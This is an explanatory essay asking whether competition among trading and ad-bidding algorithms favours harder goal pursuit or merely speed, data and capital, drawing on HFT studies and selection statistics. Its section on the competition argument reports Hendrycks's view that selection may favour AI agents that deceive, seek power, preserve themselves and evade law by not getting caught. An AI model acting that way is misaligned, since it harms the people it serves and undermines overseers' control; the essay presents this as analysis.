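# Does competition among trading and ad-bidding algorithms select for harder pursuit of goals, or only for speed, data and capital?

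## How do trading and ad-bidding algorithms compete, and why are they cited in arguments about AI?

In high-frequency trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, futures and other financial instruments, responding to events in millionths of a second or less. Online advertising uses similar programs. When someone opens a web page, programs acting for advertisers bid against one another for the empty ad spaces, and one of them wins each space a second or two later. People write these programs and choose their objectives, but nobody approves individual trades or bids.

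Writers on AI risk cite the trading and ad-bidding markets because algorithms with different owners already compete there directly, for money and at enormous volume. If competition favours systems that pursue their goals without limit, these markets are a natural place to look for evidence. But they also reward fast connections, good data and capital, which makes that effect harder to isolate.

### How trading algorithms make money

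High-frequency trading has no precise legal or regulatory definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). In *Just how fast?* (2019), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie put its share at about half of all trading on many of the world's most important markets.

Most of this trading takes place through an order book, an exchange's running list of unfilled orders to buy and sell. A trader adds to the book with a limit order, which states a quantity and a price, such as "buy 100 shares at $50.00 or less". A market order names no price and trades at once against the best-priced orders already waiting. The highest price a buyer is quoting is the bid, the lowest price a seller is quoting is the offer, and the gap between them is the spread. Exchanges commonly fill orders at the same price in order of arrival, so each price has its own queue.

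A market maker posts both a bid, the price at which it will buy, and an offer, the price at which it will sell. If the bid is $50.00, the offer is $50.01 and the share is worth the midpoint, a firm that buys at the bid and later sells at the offer makes a cent on the pair, or half a cent a trade. Bookstaber's *arms race in high frequency trading* (2009) describes the high-frequency trader as basically a market maker who also tries to acquire the positions other people are about to want. The alternative to making is "taking", which means trading against quotes somebody else has posted. According to PERC's *Trading at the Speed of Light*, a review of MacKenzie's book of that name, MacKenzie admits it took him a long time to see how much the divide between making and taking matters.

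Speed matters because takers can profit from a maker's outdated quotes. Suppose news makes the share worth $50.03 while the market maker is still offering to sell at $50.01. The first trader to accept that offer gains two cents a share at the maker's expense, which traders call picking off. With these numbers, one pick-off offsets the earnings from four ordinary trades of the same size, so the maker loses money overall once more than one trade in five is a pick-off. To avoid being picked off, the maker tries to cancel the old quote before a rival's order arrives. Both send their messages at nearly the same moment, and the exchange acts on whichever arrives first.

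Picking off stale quotes is older than today's trading speeds. A review of the same book, *Trading, from Open-Outcry to Microwave Wireless*, describes the "bandit" traders who hunted for such quotes in the late 1990s. An article in Berfrois explains that market makers today face a higher risk of being picked off when their orders are at the back of the queue. An order there trades only after everything ahead of it has gone, and by then the price is often about to move.

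All this makes latency important, the time between a market event and an algorithm's response to it. When MacKenzie first asked traders for the shortest achievable response, in 2011, they said five microseconds (millionths of a second). By September 2018, data from Eurex, Europe's leading futures exchange, indicated a response time of 84 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), in which light travels about 25 metres. By 2019, one of MacKenzie's interviewees had heard of a 42-nanosecond response.

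At that scale distance causes a significant delay, so firms pay for colocation, which means renting space for their own machines next to the exchange's. Scientific American's *A “Futurehunter” Examines the Dangers of Stock Trading* quotes a 2009 newspaper report on colocation that brought high-frequency trading to wide public attention. Firms also run their fastest algorithms on FPGAs, chips that an engineer configures for one task. These respond faster than an ordinary computer but are much less flexible, as the Berfrois article points out.

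Some trading programs learn by trial and error instead of following rules that a person wrote. Goldstein (2026) studies such programs in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, using a method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table of the expected payoff for each action in each situation, tries actions, and updates the table with the results. It can learn strategies that its owner never had in mind.

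### What happens before an ad appears

*Blink, Bid, Buy* (MacKenzie, 2022) describes what happens between a reader's click on a news page and the appearance of the ads. The article appears within a second or two, but the ad slots usually stay empty for another couple of seconds. During that time, code in the page's header tells the reader's browser to request bids from about half a dozen supply-side platforms, which are companies that sell ad slots for publishers. Each platform sends a description of the slot to possible buyers.

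Most advertisers hire a demand-side platform, a company whose software evaluates this stream of offers and decides whether to bid on each slot, and how much. One such platform told MacKenzie that it sometimes has to process tens of millions of opportunities a second, and that it has to answer each within about a fifth of a second for the answer to count. The browser passes the bids it has gathered to the publisher's ad server, which English-language news publishers nearly always get from Google. The server compares the best bid with the publisher's own fixed-price deals and makes the final choice. To win the slot, Google's systems have to beat the best bid that the browser gathered.

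The industry calls this arrangement header bidding. In *The Longest Second*, MacKenzie, Caliskan and Rommerskirchen (2023) contrast it with the older arrangement, in which Google ran the auctions centrally. A central auction takes place on an ad exchange, a marketplace that collects and ranks bids from many buyers almost instantly. In *Inside Digital Advertising*, MacKenzie and Caliskan (2025) estimate that roughly two trillion automated auctions take place each day.

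An advertiser who cares about clicks would naturally start by valuing an ad slot at the chance of a click multiplied by the value of one. If one reader in a thousand clicks and a click is worth 50 pence, the slot is worth a twentieth of a penny, which fits MacKenzie's remark that winning bids rarely exceed a fraction of a penny. The hard part is estimating the chance of a click, which depends on the site, the content around the slot and, above all, what the bidder knows about the reader. Much of that knowledge has come from cookies, which are small files that identify a browser, and from giant tables that match one company's cookies to another's.

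Advertisers commonly set a goal and a budget and leave the individual bids to software, a practice known as autobidding. They also set limits unrelated to price. Many supply a blocklist of several hundred words, and the software avoids pages that contain them. A 2017 list of common entries began with "explosion" and "terror".

### Maximizers, satisficers and bounded aims

Trading firms want profit and advertisers want customers, but those goals do not determine how hard their programs should pursue them. Writers on AI have terms for the different degrees of pursuit.

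A maximizer is an agent that always prefers more of what it pursues. It has a utility function U, which assigns a number to every outcome, and it chooses the action with the highest expected value of U. The standard example is a machine whose utility rises with every paperclip it makes, so it has a reason to turn any resource within reach into more paperclips. A program that takes every trade with a positive expected profit, however much it has already made that day, is open-ended in the same way, on a smaller scale.

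A satisficer is an agent that accepts any outcome above a set level. In the forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong describes one with a target of nine paperclips, which is satisfied once it is 90% sure of having built ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. Readers of the post objected that this treats two designs as one. The first caps the expected number of paperclips, min(E[paperclips], 9), while the second caps the actual number before averaging, E[min(paperclips, 9)]. A gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected number of ten, so an agent with the first design accepts it. An agent with the second design gives the gamble almost no value and prefers to make nine paperclips.

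"Bounded-aim design" is a broader term than either, covering any AI design whose goal, effort or reach is deliberately limited. A satisficer has a limited goal. A program with a fixed allowance of computation for each decision has limited effort, and one that may risk only a set sum, or may not bid on pages with certain words, has limited reach. A design can have one of these limits without the others. For example, a trading program may have unlimited profit as its goal but a strict cap on its positions.

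Armstrong doubts that a satisficer able to rewrite itself would stay one. Becoming a maximizer never lowers the expected value of U, and it may be the simplest way to reach the target. One reader gave an example where it is the only way. A satisficer with a target of nine paperclips enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, it can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. A satisficer would take the nine, so its expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is short of the target. If it became a maximizer, it would refuse the nine and get ten, raising the expected total to 9, which meets the target. Another reader replied that an agent that chose its whole strategy in advance would not need to rewrite itself.

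### The argument from competition

Armstrong's worry is that a bounded design might change itself. The argument from markets is that rivals would drive it out, and it goes as follows:

1. Algorithms that compete in markets such as trading and advertising differ in how hard they optimize.
2. The harder optimizers win, and their owners or imitators make more of them.
3. AI agents will face the same kind of competition.
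4. So bounded designs will disappear.

Several authors have defended something close to one step of this argument, but none of those discussed here makes the whole argument in this form.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI. The conditions are that individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI agents could meet all three, because they may differ in their goals, world models and planning ability, developers build new systems out of old ones, and customers adopt some systems more than others. He concludes that the most successful agents will probably have undesirable traits, including deception, power-seeking and a tendency to preserve themselves. He groups these traits under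 "selfishness", which he defines as behaviour that spreads the agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends.

The paper comes closest to the second premise when it discusses side-constraints, the rules an agent must obey while it pursues its goal. Hendrycks expects an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" to generally outperform one with the rule "never break the law". The first agent can do everything the second can and more, so its best available action serves its goal at least as well. This argument concerns what an agent may do in pursuit of its goal, and it leaves open whether there is a point at which the agent has enough. The paper mentions trading and advertising only in passing, as work that companies already give to AI. Hendrycks calls the paper's scenario speculative, and also lists accuracy, efficiency and simplicity among the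 properties that would help a system spread.

An essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern compares tool AIs, which advise a person who then acts, with agent AIs, which act for themselves. Gwern argues that a human who accounts for half of a trading algorithm's latency is a crippling disadvantage, which implies that competition favors autonomy. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) similarly argue in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that high-frequency algorithms decide far too fast for a person to stay in the loop, in a passage quoted in the forum post *But how likely are we to create a dangerous paperclipper*. They add that a trading algorithm may benefit from combining different sources of knowledge better, as well as from being faster.

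In a forum post, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy names algorithmic trading as a central example of AI risk. Kosoy wanted a more realistic example than the paperclip machine, and looked for an application that is both likely to use the most advanced AI and especially prone to go wrong. The post is about where a dangerous system might come from, not which of two competing systems would survive.

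### The rival reading

On another account, the same markets reward speed, data and capital, and we can learn little about goals from them. In *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, Michael Wellman (2016) listed the general ingredients of algorithmic trading for an audience of AI safety researchers. He put fast computing and communication first, then real-time data analysis and risk management, and then clever strategies. Bookstaber called the business an arms race in computer chips and throughput.

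MacKenzie reports that companies built 17 microwave links between the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's datacentre and the datacentres of New Jersey from 2010 to early 2019, because prices in Chicago often move first and microwaves travel faster than light in glass fibre. Competition eliminated the slower links, leaving three firms in the race. A company affiliated with one trading firm, Jump Trading, paid $14 million for a field across the road from the Chicago datacentre, where an antenna could save about a microsecond. The Advisor Perspectives column *I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That’s Terrifying* (2026) says that high-frequency trading used to require colocated servers and physicists with doctorates, and that quantitative hedge funds used to need millions in capital. It argues that AI agents have now lowered that barrier.

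In advertising, the corresponding assets are knowledge of the reader and control of the systems that sell the ads. A manager told MacKenzie that one publisher might need ten person-years of specialist work to move its header bidding onto its own server. Google already had the largest exchange and the dominant ad server. *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC*, the law firm Jenner & Block's summary of the American antitrust case, reports that a federal judge found in April 2025 that Google had engaged in illegal monopolization.

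On this reading, a satisficer with the fastest link out of Chicago would reach an outdated quote before a maximizer with the second fastest.

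## What would show that selection acts on how hard an algorithm pursues its goal?

To show that selection acts on how hard trading programs pursue their goals, an observer has to measure this separately from their speed, data and capital, and then check whether harder pursuit still brings more success when those are equal. A count of survivors could not show this. If most of the programs still running after ten years were maximizers, competition might have favoured them because they never settled for "enough", or simply because their owners had the fastest links.

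### Three parts of goal aggressiveness

Goal aggressiveness means how hard an algorithm pursues its objective. It has three parts, and an algorithm can be high on one and low on another.

The stopping rule determines whether the algorithm stops seeking more once it reaches some level of success. For example, a program might shut down for the day once it has made $50,000, whereas a maximizer would keep trying to make more.

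Search effort is how much computation the algorithm spends looking for a better action. One program may buy whenever a price drops by two cents, while another simulates thousands of possible order sequences before placing an order.

Stake size is the share of its capital that an algorithm risks on a given opportunity. On the same trade, one program may risk 1% and another 30%.

A single program could simulate thousands of sequences, stake 30% on the best one and still stop at $50,000. "The harder optimizer wins" therefore combines three claims, about how much a program searches, how much it stakes and when it stops. Competition might favor more search, select against large stakes and have no effect on the stopping rule.

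In finance, "aggressive" already describes trading that takes other traders' quotes. *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014) studied firms that trade the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. It labelled a firm Aggressive if more than 60% of its volume came from taking quotes and Passive if less than 20% did. This share measures order aggressiveness, not any of the three parts above. A program that mostly takes quotes can still stop at noon because it has hit its profit target, while a market maker that only posts quotes can run without a target, use enormous amounts of computation to forecast prices and commit most of its capital.

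Measuring goal aggressiveness has a difficulty of its own. If an observer judges how hard an algorithm tries by how well it does, harder optimizers win by definition. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes a related point: an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability and not the goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, dealt with this by comparing each model with its own best. They tested separately the skills that a task needs, used the results to simulate how well the model would do if it applied those skills fully, and then computed

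goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result)

If random actions earn 10, full use of the model's skills would earn 20 and the model actually earns 16, its score is 0.6. In one task, the models had to build the tallest possible two-block tower, using a noisy measuring tool as often as they liked. They were able to measure each block more times, and did so when measuring was the whole task, but here they stopped early, and most then failed to arrange the blocks as well as possible. A trading program could be scored the same way, by comparing its profit with the most it could earn by fully using its own abilities on the same connection and data.

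### The rival traits

Latency, data access, capital and infrastructure could also explain who wins. For latency, a firm's speed rank among its rivals matters most.

Capital is easy to confuse with stake size, the share of its capital that a firm commits to a position. In August 2010 a speculator had to put up $5,625 in margin, a security deposit, for each E-mini contract, according to Baron and colleagues, so twenty contracts tied up $112,500. That is 1% of the capital of a firm with $11.25 million and all the capital of a firm with $112,500. The two firms' orders look identical on the exchange, even though the smaller firm's stake size is a hundred times larger.

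Searching harder takes more computation, which slows an algorithm's response. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading programs built on language models, concludes that step-by-step reasoning improves decisions but is too slow for trades that a program must decide in microseconds. When programs have more time, the extra computation can be worth the delay. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models of different sizes, all given the same information, in a simulated market that gave better prices to faster responders. A larger model took 1.3 seconds to answer and earned 17% in a day, while one half its size took 0.6 seconds and lost 3%. Moderate compression cut the larger model's response time to 0.7 seconds and raised its return to 27%. Heavier compression cut the time to 0.56 seconds but ruined the model's answers, and it earned nothing.

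This is weak evidence about effort itself. The test used two stocks on a single day, and a larger model is more capable as well as needing more computation. Even the 0.7-second response is about eight million times as long as the 84 nanoseconds that Eurex's data indicated. But the test does show that there can be a trade-off between speed and effort when the hardware is fixed. Across firms, the two may well go together, since a rich firm can buy both.

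### Selection of a trait and selection for it

*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait, a distinction that fits this problem. There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than the alternatives present in the population would. There is selection *of* a trait when the organisms that have it do better on average, for whatever reason.

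The blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) quotes his example of a toy belonging to his young son. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs, whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. The balls come in several sizes, and all the balls of one size happen to be the same colour. Shaking the toy sends the smallest balls, which are black, to the bottom, so there is selection of black balls. But the selection is for small size, because a small green ball would also reach the bottom and a large black one would not.

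An exchange that fills orders in sequence of arrival selects for speed. If the firms with the fastest links also happen to run maximizers, mostly maximizers will survive, but this doesn't show that maximizing helped them. The useful comparison is with satisficers, programs that stop searching once a result is good enough, that also have fast links. If such programs exist and do just as well, the difference in stopping rules doesn't explain which programs survived.

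### Variation, inheritance and success

Hendrycks's argument relied on three conditions for natural selection, and each needs a translation for software that firms copy, tune and retire.

Variation means that the competing programs differ in the trait, for example that some have a profit target and others don't. Inheritance means that new programs resemble the ones they came from, as when a firm copies a profitable program's code and settings into another market, or a rival hires the engineer who wrote it. Differential success means that firms give some programs more capital or run more copies of them, and retire others.

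The result of any test depends on how it measures success. *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (Fraser Institute, 2023) opens with a 1950 passage in which the economist Armen Alchian argues that the economic system selects firms with positive profits, not maximum profits, whatever reasoning or motivation produced them. By that standard, a program with a daily target survives as long as it makes a profit. It may still fall behind if success is measured by share of the market's capital.

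Tuning can change the average program without selection. If engineers everywhere remove profit targets, the average program becomes more open-ended even though none has outcompeted another. Selection can also happen without causing a lasting change. *Morphology, Performance and Fitness* (Arnold, 1983) describes a farmer who culls an inbred flock of chickens. The cull changes the average bird, but the next generation is no different because the flock has no genetic variation. Similarly, if a firm retires its slowest programs but writes every replacement from scratch, the replacements don't inherit the survivors' speed.

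*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) combines all three conditions in one experiment. Twenty agents, all running the same language model with different written instructions, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one version of the market, it also paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. The average agent initially wrote about 309 tokens a round, a rate that would bankrupt it in the fifth round. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a mutated copy of one of the five most profitable agents.

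Over ten runs, token use fell to 160 and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although the rules did not penalize right answers or reward wrong ones. Agents that wrote less got more sums wrong, and the correlation between token use and accuracy across all 1,751 agents was 0.82. In Sober's terms, there was selection of inaccurate agents and selection for agents that used few tokens. A control market, which removed two agents at random each round, drifted if anything towards longer and more accurate answers, so mutation alone does not explain the declines.

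Tokens are a fair measure of search effort, so this market selected against effort. When the researchers instead fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose to 94%. Token use rose to 443, which was not clearly higher than the control market's 383.

### Separating the trait that pays from the ones that come with it

Pilgrim and colleagues knew which trait their market priced because they wrote the rules. An observer of a real market has to work it out from the traits and fortunes of the competitors. Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a method for doing this with animals in 1983, and it carries over directly. It uses three sets of numbers:

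- The **selection differential, S**, is the difference in a trait's average between the survivors and the whole population, whatever caused it. If success is a matter of degree, the survivors' average counts each competitor in proportion to its success.
- The **selection gradient, β**, is the effect of a trait on relative success with the other measured traits held fixed. Relative success is a competitor's success divided by the average.
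- The **matrix P** holds the variances of the traits and how strongly they vary together. If the analyst standardizes each trait, so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, P is simply a table of correlations.

The three are related by S = Pβ. When traits are standardized, a trait's differential equals its own gradient plus the sum of every other trait's gradient multiplied by that trait's correlation with the first.

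Take a population of trading programs in which speed and search effort have a correlation of 0.6, because well-funded firms buy both. Suppose that only speed pays, with a gradient of 0.5 for speed and 0 for effort. A program one standard deviation faster than average then has one and a half times the average success. The differentials are

S(speed) = 1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.5

S(effort) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 0.3

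The survivors are faster than the original population by half a standard deviation. They also search harder, by 0.3 of a standard deviation, though searching harder earned them nothing. Effort is a correlated trait. It rose because faster algorithms also tended to search harder, and speed was profitable. Someone who compared only the survivors' effort with that of the other algorithms would wrongly conclude that the market rewards hard optimization.

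An analyst who knows S and P can recover the gradients by inverting P, which gives β = P⁻¹S. With two standardized traits and a correlation r, this means subtracting r times the other trait's differential and dividing by 1 − r², which is 0.64 here:

β(speed) = (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3) / 0.64 = 0.5

β(effort) = (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.64 = 0

The calculation would have given evidence of selection for effort if the survivors' effort had risen by 0.5 instead of 0.3, because both gradients would then have been about 0.31. If speed and effort had a correlation of −0.6, as they might where everyone runs the same hardware, effort would have fallen by 0.3 and the market would seem to select against it.

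Biologists have found this result in real animals. A drought in 1977 killed most of the medium ground finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, and the survivors were larger on every trait researchers had measured. The gradients indicated selection on body weight and beak depth. CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits* reports no evidence of selection on beak length, which may have increased only because it is correlated with the other two. A gradient of 0.5 would be large for such work. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson, 2023) cites a review of thousands of estimates in which the average was 0.16.

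### What a gradient can miss

A gradient holds fixed only the traits that somebody measured. If the analyst in the example had no data on speed, the regression would give effort a gradient of 0.3, all of it due to speed. Arnold calls this a major limitation, but notes that omitting a trait does no harm if it is uncorrelated with the trait in question. Capital is the obvious worry in trading, because it probably correlates with everything. Measuring more traits helps, but Mitchell-Olds and Shaw warned in *Regression Analysis of Natural Selection* that traits that nearly always occur together are hard to separate by regression. At a correlation of 0.95, the sampling variance of each gradient is about ten times what it would be without correlation. Baron and colleagues found only 85 firms that met their definition of a high-frequency trader, which is a small sample for separating the effects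 of seven traits.

Experiments are the better way to separate the effect of pursuing a goal harder from the effects of speed, data and capital. Svensson describes how Malte Andersson cut and glued the tails of male widowbirds to find out whether long tails themselves attract mates, or whether healthy males just have both longer tails and more mates. Such an experiment is much easier with software, because a firm could run two copies of one program on the same connection with the same capital and give only one of them a profit target.

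If every competitor has the same value of a trait, the trait's variance is zero, so P has no inverse and the gradient β is undefined, not zero. This may well be true of stopping rules. Baron and colleagues presume that all the high-frequency firms in their market explicitly pursue profit, so we can learn something about speed from a regression on those firms, but nothing about satisficers. Perhaps competition removed the satisficers long ago, or perhaps nobody ever built one. Svensson recounts that the biologist Alan Grafen made a similar complaint in 1988, that the method detects selection in progress, while most biologists want to know what a trait is good for. Grafen advised altering the trait and seeing what happens, which here would mean entering a satisficer in the market.

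Finally, a trait with a gradient of zero can still raise success by increasing another trait. Suppose programs use some of their search effort overnight to find faster ways of running their own code. If one extra standard deviation of effort produces 0.6 of a standard deviation of speed, and speed has a gradient of 0.5, the extra effort raises relative success by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Yet the regression gives effort a gradient of zero, because it holds speed fixed. S, P and β are the same as in the worked example, where effort had no effect. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst would have to raise a program's effort, leave its speed free to change, and see whether it earned more.

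## What separates winners from losers among high-frequency trading firms?

The available evidence suggests that winners differ from losers mainly in relative latency, which is a firm's speed rank among its rivals. Most of that evidence comes from two studies that used records exchanges and regulators normally keep private. One followed 16 firms in the Swedish stock market for five years. The other reconstructed nine weeks of races between firms in London, including who lost them. Neither measured how hard a firm's programs pursue profit, so on that question they can show at most how much of the difference between winners and losers speed doesn't explain.

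### Sixteen firms in Sweden

Baron and colleagues first studied E-mini futures and found that revenue was concentrated in a few fast firms. Joined by Björn Hagströmer, they then studied Swedish shares. Sweden's financial regulator gave them data on every trade from 2010 to 2014, on all trading venues, with both parties identified. They chose 25 large stocks and found 16 firms that described themselves as high-frequency traders and traded at least 10 million kronor a day on at least 50 days. Their December 2017 working paper gives the detailed figures, and their 2019 article draws the same conclusions about relative latency and faster connections.

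The study's main measure of success is daily revenue, which is what a firm received for the shares it sold, minus what it paid for the shares it bought, plus the closing value of any position it still held. The median firm made 6,990 kronor a day, or about $900 at the exchange rate of late 2014. A firm at the 90th percentile made 61,354 kronor, and about a quarter of the firms lost money on average. All 16 firms trade internationally and none has its headquarters in Sweden, so these figures cover only part of their business.

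Speed was harder to measure, because an outsider cannot see when a firm's computer notices something. The researchers therefore started timing when another trader took one of the firm's quotes, an event the firm could not miss. If the firm then took a quote itself within a second, in the same stock and on the same venue, they recorded the time between the two trades. The firm's "Decision Latency" for the month is the 0.1% quantile of those times, so only one in a thousand is shorter. For a firm with 20,000 such pairs of trades, it is roughly the 20th shortest time. This comes close to the firm's best speed without depending on a single odd timestamp.

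The fastest firm's Decision Latency fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. Across firms, it ranged from 42 microseconds at the 10th percentile to half a second at the 90th. Only about half of the firms reacted at close to the leaders' speed. Baron and colleagues suggest that the others may use their computing power differently, perhaps to make better sense of news or order flow. If so, some of the slow firms may search hardest.

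### Rank matters more than microseconds

The main regression uses 737 observations, each of them one firm in one month:

revenue = a + b₁ × log(latency) + b₂ × (fastest firm) + b₃ × (one of the five fastest) + other traits + month

Each of the two speed-rank variables equals 1 if its description fits the firm and 0 otherwise, so the fastest firm scores 1 on both. The other traits are the firm's largest position during the day, its position at the close, how long it typically held shares, and its order aggressiveness.

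When latency is the only trait in the regression, a firm one standard deviation slower than average, on the log scale, earns 14,020 kronor a day less. Adding the two rank variables reduces the difference to 1,063 kronor, which is indistinguishable from zero.

After accounting for the other traits, a firm outside the five fastest earns revenue of 10,894 kronor a day. A place in the top five adds 15,451 kronor, and being first adds another 24,639. The fastest firm therefore earns 50,984 kronor a day, nearly five times as much as a firm outside the top five, because a firm that arrives a microsecond after the winner gets nothing.

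These estimates are rough, with standard errors about half their size (8,009 kronor for the top-five premium and 12,249 for the first-place premium). The fivefold gap is also calculated for firms with the same latency in microseconds, though the fastest firm has a lower one. The regression's estimate for microseconds implies that slower firms earn slightly more, which would narrow the gap, but that estimate is smaller than its standard error.

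The result also depends somewhat on how one ranks the firms. When a price level in the order book empties, fast firms rush to post the first new quote there. Baron and colleagues ranked the firms by how often they won that contest, which requires no timestamps. On this ranking, first place carries a premium of 51,684 kronor a day, and the rest of the top five have no clear advantage. When they instead used each firm's average response time, counting only responses under a millisecond, neither the first-place premium nor the top-five premium was distinguishable from zero once they included the other traits. Perhaps firms win trades with their very fastest responses, which an average hides.

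*The Importance of Low Latency to Order Book Imbalance Trading Strategies* (2020) simulated competition among traders that used the same strategy at different distances from the exchange. Only the nearest trader made money consistently, even when its lead was slight. Because the traders all used the same strategy, harder pursuit of profit can't explain the difference.

### More trades, but not clearly better ones

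The fast Swedish firms had higher revenue than the slow ones mostly because they traded more, rather than because they earned more on each krona they traded. In the regression for trading volume, a slow firm trades 198 million kronor a day and the fastest trades 680 million, about 3.4 times as much.

Revenue per krona traded shows no stable relationship with speed. Without controls for firms' other traits, ranking among the five fastest is associated with 19 extra kronor per million traded, and ranking first with a further 7, both well within the margin of error. With those controls, the figures rise to 44 and 58, but only the second is statistically significant, and only weakly. In the same regression, firms that are slower in microseconds earn more per million. Baron and colleagues conclude that the fastest firms process information no more accurately than others, but that their speed lets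 them capture more opportunities.

If the leading firms had won by searching harder for good trades, their trades should have been better. The study offers some evidence against that explanation, but it is limited for two reasons. First, revenue per krona is a very noisy measure, so a modest improvement in trade quality would be hard to detect. Its persistence coefficient from one month to the next is only 0.11, compared with 0.63 for a firm's revenue, where 1 is perfect persistence. Second, the fast firms' trades do look better over a shorter horizon. Ten seconds after a top-five firm took a quote, the price had moved about 16% further in its favour than it did for slower firms. That could reflect better forecasts, or these firms may just have been first to react to news.

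A trading program with no stopping rule would also make more trades at the same margin, even if it were no faster. Suppose two equally fast programs both earn 60 kronor per million traded. One stops for the day when it has made 6,000 kronor, after trading 100 million. The other has no target, trades 400 million and makes 24,000. Like the fast firms in Sweden, the second program makes more trades but no better ones. The Swedish result is therefore evidence against a harder search for better trades, but it doesn't show whether the firms' programs differ in when they stop.

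The fast firms do not seem to have earned more by taking bigger risks, because their Sharpe ratios (average return divided by how much returns vary) were also higher. The ratio was about 2.3 for slow firms, 7.9 for firms ranked second to fifth in speed, and 12.1 for the fastest. Size does not fully explain the difference in earnings either, since the fast firms also earned more per krona of capital, which Baron and colleagues estimated from the largest position each firm ever took.

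### Large positions went with lower revenue

The regression's closest measure of stake size is a firm's largest position of the day. When this was one standard deviation higher, revenue was 21,008 kronor a day lower, a difference larger than the premium for being in the top five. This does not necessarily mean that large stakes reduce revenue.

The study divides a firm's position by its trading volume rather than its capital, so two firms with the same size of stake can get different scores. Suppose two firms have equal capital and each holds at most 50 million kronor of shares. If the first trades 500 million a day and the second trades 100 million, the first scores 0.1 and the second 0.5. The second scores higher only because it trades less, and firms that trade less earn less.

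The other regressions suggest that this accounts for much of the result. A one-standard-deviation increase in the same ratio is associated with 183 million kronor less trading a day, but has no clear relation to revenue per krona. Baron and colleagues interpret the result as a reward for tight control of inventory. A market maker that fails to sell what it has bought ends up with a large position it never wanted, because of poor risk management rather than a bold bet. These results don't show what would happen to a firm that deliberately risked more of its capital on each opportunity.

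### Seven changes of rank

A firm's speed is correlated with its other traits, such as the engineers it employs and its research budget. To better isolate the effect of speed, Baron and colleagues studied two upgrades, in March 2011 and September 2012, when the Stockholm exchange began selling a faster colocation connection. Some firms didn't buy the faster connection immediately, so the speed ranking changed. The researchers compared each firm's results in the full month before each upgrade with its results in the second full month after.

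Very few firms changed rank. After the first upgrade two firms rose and three fell, and after the second one rose and one fell. Comparing risers with fallers leaves out every firm whose rank stayed the same, including some that became faster without overtaking anyone. Average daily revenue went from 9,537 to 52,770 kronor for the three risers and from 31,557 to 32,811 kronor for the four fallers, so the risers gained 41,978 kronor more.

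Risers and fallers compete for the same trades, so the fallers are an imperfect control group. Every trade that a riser takes from a faller counts twice in the difference between the groups, once as a gain and once as a loss. But the fallers' revenue barely changed, so nearly all of the estimated difference comes from the risers' gain.

These seven cases also give some reason to doubt that speed brings only more trades. The risers' volume grew by 29% while their revenue grew more than fivefold. Their revenue per million kronor traded went from a loss of 21 kronor to a gain of 88. The fallers also improved on this measure, by 75 kronor. The difference between the groups is not statistically significant, and with three firms in one group and four in the other, it could easily be chance. Baron and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

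Still, the comparison has one advantage over the regression, because it measures each firm against its own earlier results. A firm is unlikely to have changed what its programs pursue in the same few months. If the programs of the firms that rose were maximizers in May, they were presumably maximizers in March too, so maximizing can't explain why those firms suddenly earned more.

### The races, with their losers

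When two programs race to trade on the same outdated quote, ordinary market data shows the winner's trade but not the loser's order, because the losing order never changed the order book.

*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses London Stock Exchange messages to identify firms that lost races to trade or cancel. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain 2.2 billion messages, covering the 350 largest British stocks over 43 trading days in 2015. The exchange notifies a firm when its order to trade immediately expires because the quote has gone, and rejects a market maker's request to cancel a quote that somebody has already taken. The messages record the time and sender of each failed attempt.

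The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went for the same price in the same stock, and at least one succeeded and one failed. Their messages also had to be so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. That limit, typically about 180 microseconds, depended on how quickly the exchange processed the first message.

The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the losing message reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's system reversed the order. A race was worth about £2 on average. The races in one stock lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, but races accounted for 22% of the trading volume in FTSE 100 stocks.

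Six firms won 82% of the races and took 85% of the losses. The most successful firm won 21% of all races and was the first loser in another 18%. The runner-up won 18% and lost 27%. Luck plays a part within this group, but the larger divide is between these six and all other firms, which were rarely in contention.

Valuing a trade more highly does little to help an algorithm win such a race. The signal is public and the profitable response is obvious, so a program that values the trade ten times as highly sends the same order, no sooner. Extra computation would only delay it. But this is true almost by definition, because Aquilina and colleagues set out to find the trades that are mainly contests of speed. On their main count, 78% of FTSE 100 volume occurs outside races, and on their broadest count, 56% does. Better forecasts or a more thorough search could matter more in those trades.

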